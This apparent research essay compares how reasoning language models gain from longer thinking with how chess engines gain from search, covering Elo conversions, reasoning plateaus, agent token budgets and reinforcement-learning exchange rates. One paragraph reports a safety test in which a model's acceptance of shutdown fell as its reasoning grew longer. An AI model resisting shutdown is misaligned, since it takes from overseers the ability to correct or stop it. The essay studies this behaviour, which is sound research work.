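Longer thinking gained 72 points per doubling, close to Stockfish's 73, while extra samples gained only 16 to 26. This comparison somewhat favours longer thinking, because the sampling began after o1 had used its maximum thinking time, when further thinking might also have gained less. The difference is smaller in chess, where Stockfish gained only about a fifth more from eight times the time than from eight parallel threads.

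The gain of 179 points comes from *The Coupling Tax* and mostly reflects answers that the lower cap had cut off. Raising the cap on other tasks gives equally erratic gains. *CurveBench* (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter vision model to work out which closed curves in a picture lie inside which others. Raising its limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased accuracy on easy pictures from 2.8% to 21.7%, or 393 Elo, and on hard ones from 4.6% to 7.9%, or 100 Elo. A chess engine stopped mid-search still has a legal move to play, so chess measurements don't include gains from letting answers finish.

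For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest MATH problems, the conversion to Elo gives only a minimum. Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points over a 30-fold increase in thinking tokens. A gain of that size equals the fewest Elo points, 200, when it is centred on 50%. The model therefore gained an average of at least 41 Elo points per doubling.

### Why the match with Stockfish may be chance

A chess game and a question on the AIME benchmark are both arbitrary units of competition, and there is no reason to treat them as equal. A chess game consists of dozens of moves, and small advantages on each move accumulate into a large advantage over the game. Using a longer unit widens the Elo gap between two players even if neither gets stronger. If one player wins 60% of games, that is a lead of 70 Elo. If the same two players play nine-game matches and only the match result counts, the better player wins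 73% of matches, a lead of 176 Elo.

Differences in difficulty also distort the figure, because a benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, whereas the opponent in a self-play match has one strength. Suppose half the problems are 400 points easier than average and half are 400 points harder. To go from 20% to 80% overall, a model's rating against the average problem has to rise by about 950 points, not 482. At 80%, it solves 99% of the easy half and 61% of the hard half, so almost all further progress has to come from the hard problems. The gain on each problem would be 143 points per doubling, but calculating it from the overall score gives 72. Two benchmarks with different spreads of difficulty can therefore give different slopes for the same improvement.

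Both scales also have limits. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%, so its rating can't be more than 511 points above the benchmark's. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, so its rating can't fall much more than 191 points below it. In chess, draws compress the differences. The Stockfish project has an alternative rating that counts only pairs of games in which one side came out ahead. In 60-second games, eight times the time raised Stockfish 14's rating on that scale by 171 points with one set of openings and 157 with another, compared with 118 and 64 on the ordinary Elo scale.

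The choice of chess figure matters even more. Stockfish gains between 21 and 146 Elo per doubling, depending on the version, the openings and the length of the game, so a figure of 50 or 120 for language models would also have matched some chess result. The figure of 72 suggests that doubling the thinking on competition maths changes the odds by the same order of magnitude as doubling the search in chess, but it isn't evidence that both follow the same law.

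An exchange rate avoids the conversion because it compares the compute needed for equal performance. The Stockfish project points out that its version, equivalent time odds, doesn't depend on the definition of Elo. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the same kind of measure for agents, namely the lowest spending at which each reaches a chosen score.

### When more thinking stops helping

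In chess, the gains from longer search usually shrink slowly, and even where Leela's rating levelled off, searching longer didn't make it noticeably worse. Language models often reach a plateau much sooner. The model in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* gained nothing measurable from thinking beyond 256 tokens on GSM8K and MATH. On the AIME, some of its attempts never settled on an answer, which lowered its accuracy at every budget. In *LightThinker++* (2026), an agent's accuracy rose quickly, levelled off at around 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, and stayed flat up to 110,000. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models by release date and finds a plateau in every period it examines.

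Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues built tasks to look for this, since accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are, which is always two. The models were nearly perfect with little or no reasoning. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant Python code instead of probabilities, it fell to about 80%, while o3 improved with longer reasoning.

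Familiar wording caused similar errors. Some questions resembled the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often tried to apply the paradox's solution, and their accuracy fell as they reasoned longer. Adding more distractions tended to help, probably because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

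In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were weaker predictors. Giving it examples of other students with their actual grades largely prevented this shift, much as exact results keep a game search from relying on bad estimates.

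The largest fall was on counting questions with five distractions, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30%, a loss of 294 Elo. The researchers sampled five answers to each question without setting a budget and ranked them by length. The model may have written its longest answers because it was already confused, so the drop doesn't show what would happen if a user asked for more thinking. This fall didn't appear when the researchers set budgets. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's longest answers were also less accurate when no budget was set, but with set budgets its accuracy rose, fell and rose again.

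Longer reasoning can change a model's results on safety tests as well as its accuracy. In one test, models answer questions about how they feel about being shut down. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning grew longer, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Results on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy.

Doubling the thinking tokens can make a reasoning model do worse on some questions, while doubling ordinary chess search rarely makes an engine play worse. This is probably because a reasoning model can mistake an irrelevant sentence for part of the problem, and each further step can build on that mistake. A chess engine can misjudge a position, but its rules prevent it from adding a piece or changing the aim of the game during a search.

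### Agents that run for hours

Most recent work on long tasks uses agents, which run programs, read the results and continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. It also used earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, with limits of up to 100 million tokens. The token counts include everything the model read and wrote.

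In the main experiment, the team allowed 16,000 thinking tokens per model call, so larger budgets allowed more steps and more submissions rather than one longer chain of thought. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. In one version of the test, the model was told whether each submission was correct and could try again up to 999 times. The attempt ended with the first correct answer, so more tokens could never lower the score, and the resulting curve can't show the kind of harm that Gema and colleagues found.

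Scores on FrontierMath (research-level maths problems), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many subjects) kept rising as budgets grew well beyond those that published tests normally use. Splitting the budget across several separate attempts worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks where the agent had to keep working in the same environment.

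The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the team work, reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. If that means percentage points, the gain is at least 53 Elo per doubling. If it is relative to the earlier score, a rise from 40% to 50%, for example, would give only 21 Elo per doubling. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

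Cybersecurity tasks have shown steadier gains. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which is the straight line that Ord described. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved agents' results on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps by up to 59%, with no plateau. *Beyond Success Rate* found that more spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but that higher-spending models often did no better on a defensive test of investigating security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that test and cost less than some of its competitors.

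The gain can also be measured by the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, for an agent to still complete it 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14, or about 57% per doubling. With the same increase, another recent model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, or about 51% per doubling.

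The increase can be far steeper when the problem grows slowly with the size of its answer. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on questions about diagrams and estimated the answer size at which each model was right half the time. A tenfold increase in tokens multiplied this size by about 1,700, or roughly 9 times per doubling, so each doubling let the models handle answers with almost one more digit. Smaller models showed a similar effect, partly because more of their attempts finished within the token limit. This result can't be put on the same scale as AISI's figures, because an extra digit in a count and an extra hour of hacking are different kinds of difficulty.

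Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that graphs of agents' progress usually leave out what the work costs. AISI's data from 289 software and cybersecurity tasks suggest that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If so, an agent's total cost rises with the length of the task, but its cost per hour of human work stays about the same. The estimate uses the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task, so it leaves out failed attempts and tasks that no agent solved.

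## What happens when language models play board games themselves?

When a language model plays chess or Hex, it can be compared with a specialised game program on the same task, and Elo has the same meaning for both. If a reasoning model's maths scores are compared with Stockfish's chess results, the task differs as well as the system.

### Searching on an imagined board

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on text records of chess, Hex, Connect Four and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting pieces. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the next position, lists the legal moves and predicts each one's chance of winning. It learned these predictions from game engines, and for chess mostly from one-second Stockfish searches. MAV has the architecture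 of a language model but can't hold a conversation, because it was trained only on game data.

The team first used MAV inside a Monte Carlo tree search. In chess, MAV evaluated positions and also replaced the game engine, working out each new position and recognising the end of a game. The search valued a position by the best chance of winning among its moves, and it avoided any branch where MAV's text didn't follow the required format. In Hex, a game engine applied the rules while MAV evaluated the positions, because MAV hadn't had enough training in tracking Hex positions.

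| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | | |
| Elo per doubling above 100 | 63 | 52 | 47 | 71 |

A simple tree search with random playouts is rated 0 in each game, so ratings can't be compared across columns. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder way of scoring moves. In chess, the scoring method made a difference of 50 Elo, so part of the first gain in the Connect Four and Hex columns probably comes from better scoring.

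For Jones's Hex programs, a tenfold increase in training gained 500 Elo and had the same effect as a 15-fold increase in search, which implies that each doubling of search gained about 130 Elo. MAV gained 71 Elo per doubling in the same game. Errors in tracking the board can't explain the difference, because MAV's search used a real Hex engine. But the two studies tested different ranges of search against different opponents, and Jones's programs learned through search while MAV learned from an engine's finished evaluations.

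In chess, MAV almost always predicted the board after a move correctly. It did so for essentially all puzzle positions and for 99.6% of random arrangements that don't occur in normal games. If errors were independent, even the lower rate would leave 92% of boards correct after 20 moves. Speed was a bigger problem, since a search of 100 simulations took about 40 seconds and one of 2,000 took 12 minutes, while the Stockfish opponents had 2 seconds per move.

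### Writing the search out as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained MAV to do the whole search in a single answer. The prompt sets the depth of the search tree and the number of moves to consider in each position. MAV then writes out the tree, evaluates the positions and carries the results back to the first move. The training examples were trees of Stockfish evaluations, so MAV learned from an engine both how to search and how to evaluate positions.

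MAV produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its rating rose with the number of tokens. The paper plots these gains without listing the ratings, so we can't calculate an exact Elo gain per doubling to compare with the outside search. The largest tree in the test had a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, so it held at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions, about a fifth as many as the smallest outside search. The team stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions.

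### How much search can training absorb?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play chess without search. The networks learned to predict Stockfish 16's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. In play, they score every legal move once and pick the best. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs.

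Stockfish produced the training labels by searching for 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, about 24 years of computing time in total. The system also used Stockfish during play in some games it was winning. When five moves all looked almost certain to win, the network could switch between plans without ever finishing the game, so Stockfish checked the position and chose one of the five.

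| Player | Search in play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-million-parameter transformer | none | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| 136-million-parameter transformer | none | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move suggestions only | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move suggestions only | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
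| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

On puzzles, the largest transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports the same result for a similar network. In full games, the largest transformer was 171 Elo weaker than AlphaZero and 412 Elo weaker than the Stockfish engine that labeled its training data. Halving Stockfish's time lowers its rating by roughly 140 Elo in very fast games, so the 412-point gap corresponds to about three halvings. By that rough measure, the transformer plays about as well as Stockfish would with an eighth of the search time used to produce the labels.

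Using more search to label the training data didn't help, at least for a small network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per label, a 9-million-parameter network solved 83.3% of puzzles instead of 84.0%. A larger network trained on the same games did improve, so the small network was limited by its capacity to learn rather than by the quality of the labels.

Training the transformer to replace search didn't necessarily reduce the arithmetic per move. The transformer processes 79 tokens for each of about 30 legal moves, which takes roughly 1.3 trillion operations. AlphaZero's network is a tenth of the size and applies its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so 400 simulations take about 1.4 trillion operations. The transformer was still about five times faster, probably because it can score many moves in parallel, while each step of a tree search depends on earlier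 ones.

### Reasoning models at the board

General language models played chess badly until recently. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) rated OpenAI's o3, set to low effort, at 758 on the Chess.com scale, where the average player is rated about 611.

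By October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had estimated ratings of 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high effort, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). The rise since o3 is clearly very large, but the 1,400-point figure is inexact because these ratings use the Lichess scale and come from only 32 games per model.

More thinking usually improves play. When Kolasani and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, and the share of its moves that matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Running several copies side by side helped less. A medium-effort copy that combined moves proposed by low-effort copies did slightly better than a medium-effort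 copy alone when there were three proposers, and slightly worse when there were five.

Comparisons on current models are too small to show how much rating each doubling of cost adds. On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 4 Argon has a rating of 2,124 at high effort and 2,025 at medium, and high effort costs at least eight times as much per game. Taken at face value, the gain is at most 32 Elo per doubling of cost. But the high-effort version had played only six games, and the 95% margin on the difference is about 300 points either way.

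### Keeping track of the pieces

An engine can't make an illegal move, but a language model has to learn or work out which moves are allowed. Kolasani and colleagues had language models play against an opponent that moved at random. On average, 72% of games by models without reasoning ended because the model failed to give a valid move or command, compared with 24% for reasoning models. These failures include formatting errors as well as illegal moves.

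The models in that test could ask for a list of legal moves. Without that list, Grok 3 Mini's score at low effort fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's from 95% to 87%. Newer models seem to follow the rules much better. In chessbenchllm, a model forfeits the game if it plays a second illegal move after a warning, so a model that often forfeited this way could hardly keep a rating near 2,000.

Playing a legal move in the current position is easier than keeping track of the board through a long line of imagined moves. Bhaskar and colleagues asked models to write out the best continuation and checked the moves with Stockfish, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%.

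| Model | First move sound, ordinary positions | Whole line sound, ordinary positions | First move sound, puzzles | Whole line sound, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 61.5% | 81.9% | 65.1% |

In ordinary positions, nearly three in ten of the lines that began with a sound move went wrong later. The model may have lost track of a piece, or it may have tracked the board correctly but misjudged the position. These chess tests can't separate the two causes because none of them compares the board described in a model's reasoning with the true board after every imagined move, at several levels of effort.

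A model can also reason at length without ever giving a move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) allows a million tokens per puzzle, yet an audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their budget before answering. Epoch AI then changed the test to ask for an immediate answer when the budget runs out. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40% of the puzzles. The two best human players in a small comparison solved 75%, one of them in an average of two minutes per puzzle.

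### The exchange rate the data can't settle

MAV provides some of the data needed to calculate an exchange rate. Schultz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, with 1 billion parameters and fewer passes through the data, using about 4.3 times less training compute. Without search, it was 58 Elo weaker than the larger model. If it gained as much from the same amount of search as the larger model did, it would still be 58 Elo weaker.

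If both models already search more than 100 positions, a gain of 63 Elo per doubling means that the smaller one needs about 1.9 times as many positions to catch up. Each position takes 1/2.7 of the compute, so the smaller model's total is 0.7 times the larger model's. For a tenfold cut in training, this gives an exchange rate of about 0.6. If the larger model doesn't search, the rate is much higher. Its first 100 simulations gained only 68 Elo, so the smaller model might need nearly 100 to close the 58 Elo gap. That would take up to 37 times the larger model's compute, which gives a rate of about 300 for a tenfold cut in training.

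The rate of 15 in Hex lies between these values, but almost any plausible rate would too. The comparison is missing the smaller model's rating at several search budgets and the larger model's rating between 1 and 100 simulations.

Ruoss and colleagues didn't add search to their transformers, so their results show only the gain from training. On the same data, the transformers gained about 185 Elo for each tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 500 for a tenfold increase in training compute in Hex. If they gained as much from search as Leela did, a network a tenth of the size would need about seven times as many evaluations to match the larger one, and would use slightly less compute in total. Every network trained on the same labels, which took 24 years of Stockfish's work, and counting that work would change the training side of the exchange rate.

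For general reasoning models, both sides are missing. None of these tests combines known training compute with enough games at several token budgets.

### Is written-out reasoning the same search?

MAV's written trees are a form of search, since the model follows the same procedure as an engine and plays better with a larger tree. General reasoning models may do something similar with less structure. If so, searching in text takes a lot of computation. Generating 1,000 tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 trillion operations. A recent Leela network, which applies 240 million parameters to 64 squares, uses about 31 billion operations per evaluation, so it could make nearly 200 evaluations with the same computation.

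A model can also learn from written analysis during training, as it can from engine search. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a Leela network and had it explain a position, then the positions after three promising moves. Another model merged these explanations, and the researchers trained the system on the result. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. This resembles AlphaZero's training loop, except that Stockfish filtered out bad moves. The finished model was weaker than the Leela network it drew on, so the written analysis added less strength than was lost in putting the network's knowledge into words.

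The other reading is that reasoning models rely mainly on judgment. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes them as using pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the options, as people do. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations cover only about 24 plies in all, far fewer than an engine examines, although they may leave out much of the thinking. But narrowing the options doesn't require language. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that an earlier Leela network plays at grandmaster level from a single evaluation.

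Better evidence for a difference is that a language model has to use thinking tokens to reconstruct the board and check the rules before any search begins, which an engine does with almost no computation. An earlier version of *ChessArena* (2025) found that models without special reasoning training often skipped their analysis when they received a list of legal moves. Without the list, they went through the pieces one by one and often chose better moves.

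Language models therefore most likely use some tokens to search and others to track the board, which a simulator does for an engine. An experiment could separate these two uses by showing a reasoning model the exact board after each move it imagines. If its Elo per doubling then rose to an engine's level, tracking the board would explain most of the gap. If it didn't, the model would probably be using its extra tokens for something other than engine-like search.

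## How does reinforcement learning change the exchange between training and thinking?

Among the chess programs in these comparisons, Ruoss and colleagues' transformers learned from Stockfish's evaluations, Leela learned by playing against itself, and general language models learned mostly from text. All of this counts as training compute, but a tenfold increase in that compute may be worth a different amount of search in each case. Jones's rate of 15 applies only to self-play with search inside it.

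A reasoning model is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that such techniques differ in how much capability they add for the same compute.

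Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that it took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

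### One result for a whole answer

A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, often 16. It gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions then rescale these scores. The update makes the tokens in positively scored answers more likely and those in negatively scored answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

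This makes hard problems very inefficient to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, so the model needs about 63 groups on average before it learns anything. AlphaZero learns much more from each practice game, because search gives it a recommendation to imitate at every move.

The imbalance grows with the length of the task. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A model might write a million tokens on such a task and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information.

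### Ten times the training for three times the thinking

Ord used OpenAI's graphs for o1 to compare reinforcement learning with longer thinking. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Converted to Elo, each doubling of reinforcement learning added about 36 points, half the 72 added by each doubling of thinking.

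Increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold therefore has the same effect as increasing thinking 100-fold. A developer who cuts reinforcement learning tenfold needs only about 3 times as much thinking to make up for it, whereas in Hex a tenfold cut in training requires 15 times as much search.

Ord checked this against later models. A graph from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, or about 40 Elo per doubling. Compared with o1, o3 had about ten times as much of this training and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software test and on GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for the model's reinforcement learning and inferred that it was probably another tenfold increase. Other improvements between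 these models may also have reduced token use, so the effect of reinforcement learning could be smaller than these comparisons suggest.

In a separate analysis, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the previous version, often called Claude 3.6, which he assumed 3.7 was trained from. He extended 3.7's trend line back to the number of tokens that 3.6 used. The gap between that line and 3.6's performance at that point is the gain from training alone, and the rest of 3.7's improvement comes from longer reasoning.

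| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The AIME figure probably overstates the share of the gain from longer reasoning, because a straight line can't continue down to 0%. Fitting a curve would attribute more of the gain to training, though Ord found that training's share was still much less than half.

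A developer who skipped the training probably couldn't keep 82% of the gain on MATH. The older model hadn't learned to make good use of reasoning 30 times as long, so without reinforcement learning most of the 28 points would probably disappear too. Training reduces the need for search in Hex, but here it also makes much longer thinking worthwhile, so training and thinking can be traded over a wider range.

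### When a low rate is still a good deal

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute if pretraining uses far more. In Ord's example of the step from o1 to o3, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of 9%. If a company uses 100 units of compute to train a model and 100 to run it, 9 more units of training can give the same performance with a third of the thinking, which saves 67 units.

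The calculation changes once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a level that xAI's Grok 4 appeared to have reached by July 2025. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute then multiplies total training compute by 5.5. If training took 100 units before, the increase adds 450, and it saves compute overall only if running the model would otherwise have taken more than 675 units. A widely used model could still exceed that, but a model used for a few difficult problems probably wouldn't.

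### The step from Hex to pretraining

Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the improvement from one GPT model to the next, where each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He drew on Jones and Epoch AI for the estimate that 100 times as much training compute has roughly the same effect as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude in the inference figure, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

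At Jones's headline rate, replacing a hundredfold increase in training takes 15 × 15 = 225 times the search. Squaring that gives about 51,000 times the reinforcement learning, roughly a twentieth of Ord's figure. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites the same two studies for the estimate that ten times the inference is worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. A hundredfold increase in pretraining would then be worth between 100 and 10,000 times the inference. The factor of 1,000 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

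If *r* is the exchange rate for a tenfold increase in pretraining, a hundredfold increase is worth a factor of *r*² in thinking and, by Ord's rule, *r*⁴ in reinforcement learning. Doubling *r* therefore multiplies the reinforcement learning factor by 16.

| Source of the rate | Rate *r* | Thinking worth 100 times the pretraining | Reinforcement learning worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, medium questions | 2 to 7 | 4 to 49 times | 16 to 2,400 times |
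| Hex refit, near perfect play | 5 | 25 times | 625 times |
| Hex, Jones's headline rate | 15 | 225 times | 51,000 times |
| Ord's reading | 32 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Hex refit, low strength | 40 | 1,600 times | 2,600,000 times |

Ord illustrated his figure with the 200,000 chips that trained Grok 4. To multiply the computing power by a million, xAI would have to replace each chip with five datacenters the size of the existing one, and the training run would use as much electricity as the world produces in five years. At Jones's rate, xAI would have to replace each chip with a quarter of a datacenter, and the run would use three months of the world's electricity. That is still far out of reach, so Ord's practical conclusion holds after the correction, but it doesn't hold at the lower rates in the table, some of which would require only tens or hundreds of times as much reinforcement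 learning.

A more basic problem is that Jones's programs had no pretraining. They learned entirely by reinforcement learning, so his rate doesn't directly measure how much thinking can replace training on text. It is better compared with Ord's own rate of 3. Ten times the reinforcement learning had the same effect as 15 times the search in Hex, but only 3 times the thinking in o1.

In a more relevant comparison by MIRI, language models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. That is close to Jones's 15, although a smaller model usually needs fewer operations per token, which would make the rate lower if measured in operations. The comparison also covers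 only one test and groups models by total training compute, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from other improvements.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that Ord had estimated his rate from slopes based on a few points on OpenAI's graphs, which had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper had already answered part of this objection by reproducing a version with relative compute marked, which confirms his reading of the scale. But there are still few points, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which details of the training affected the slope.

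Epoch AI also expected better methods to have made the slope steeper since o1. It cited experiments by Khatri and colleagues, run with far less compute than OpenAI used, in which their ScaleRL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, ten times the reinforcement learning would help as much as ten times the thinking. Matching a GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 times the reinforcement learning on Ord's reading of Jones, or 225 times at Jones's headline rate.

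The reply also estimated how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Part of that fall may reflect small models' strength on benchmarks in particular, since Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models (ones trained on another model's outputs) seem more brittle.

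Epoch AI agrees that extra thinking is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking. It adds that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking could solve before, and that these tasks usually require long outputs. Such tasks have no exchange rate between training and thinking before that training, because more thinking can't replace it.

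### Newer training curves

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. ScaleRL had a B of about 2 in one set of tests, so this took about four times the compute, after which the curve flattens.

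A recipe's ceiling can therefore matter more than its slope. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%, a gain that more compute alone could not have produced. Raising the limit on answer length during training from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. The return to reinforcement learning thus depends on how long the model may think while it trains, so Ord's two slopes aren't separate properties of training and thinking.

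The curves were predictable as long as the recipe stayed the same. The team fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, while Ord's argument extends a trend by several orders of magnitude. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how quickly such forecasts can diverge. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to two training runs, and the fits were almost identical. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, one run followed the straight line more closely and the other flattened. They also cite Meta's report of straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

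The slope also depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models pretrained on more games started higher and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. A rate like Ord's is therefore specific to the pretrained model behind it. With a better pretrained model, the same increase in reinforcement learning could match the gain from a larger increase in thinking.

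For one of the smallest chess models, given a single attempt at each puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the larger models had 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, more reinforcement learning barely helped, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Sampling 16 answers and checking them exactly gives most of the benefit of that reinforcement learning.

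### Turning search into training data

Jones describes AlphaZero's training as a loop in which the network learns from its own search and then makes the next search stronger. Language model developers can do something similar by letting a model think for a long time, keeping the solutions that pass a check and training the next model on them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes search and training as two ways of getting the same result, with search producing it anew for each question and training building it into the model's parameters once.

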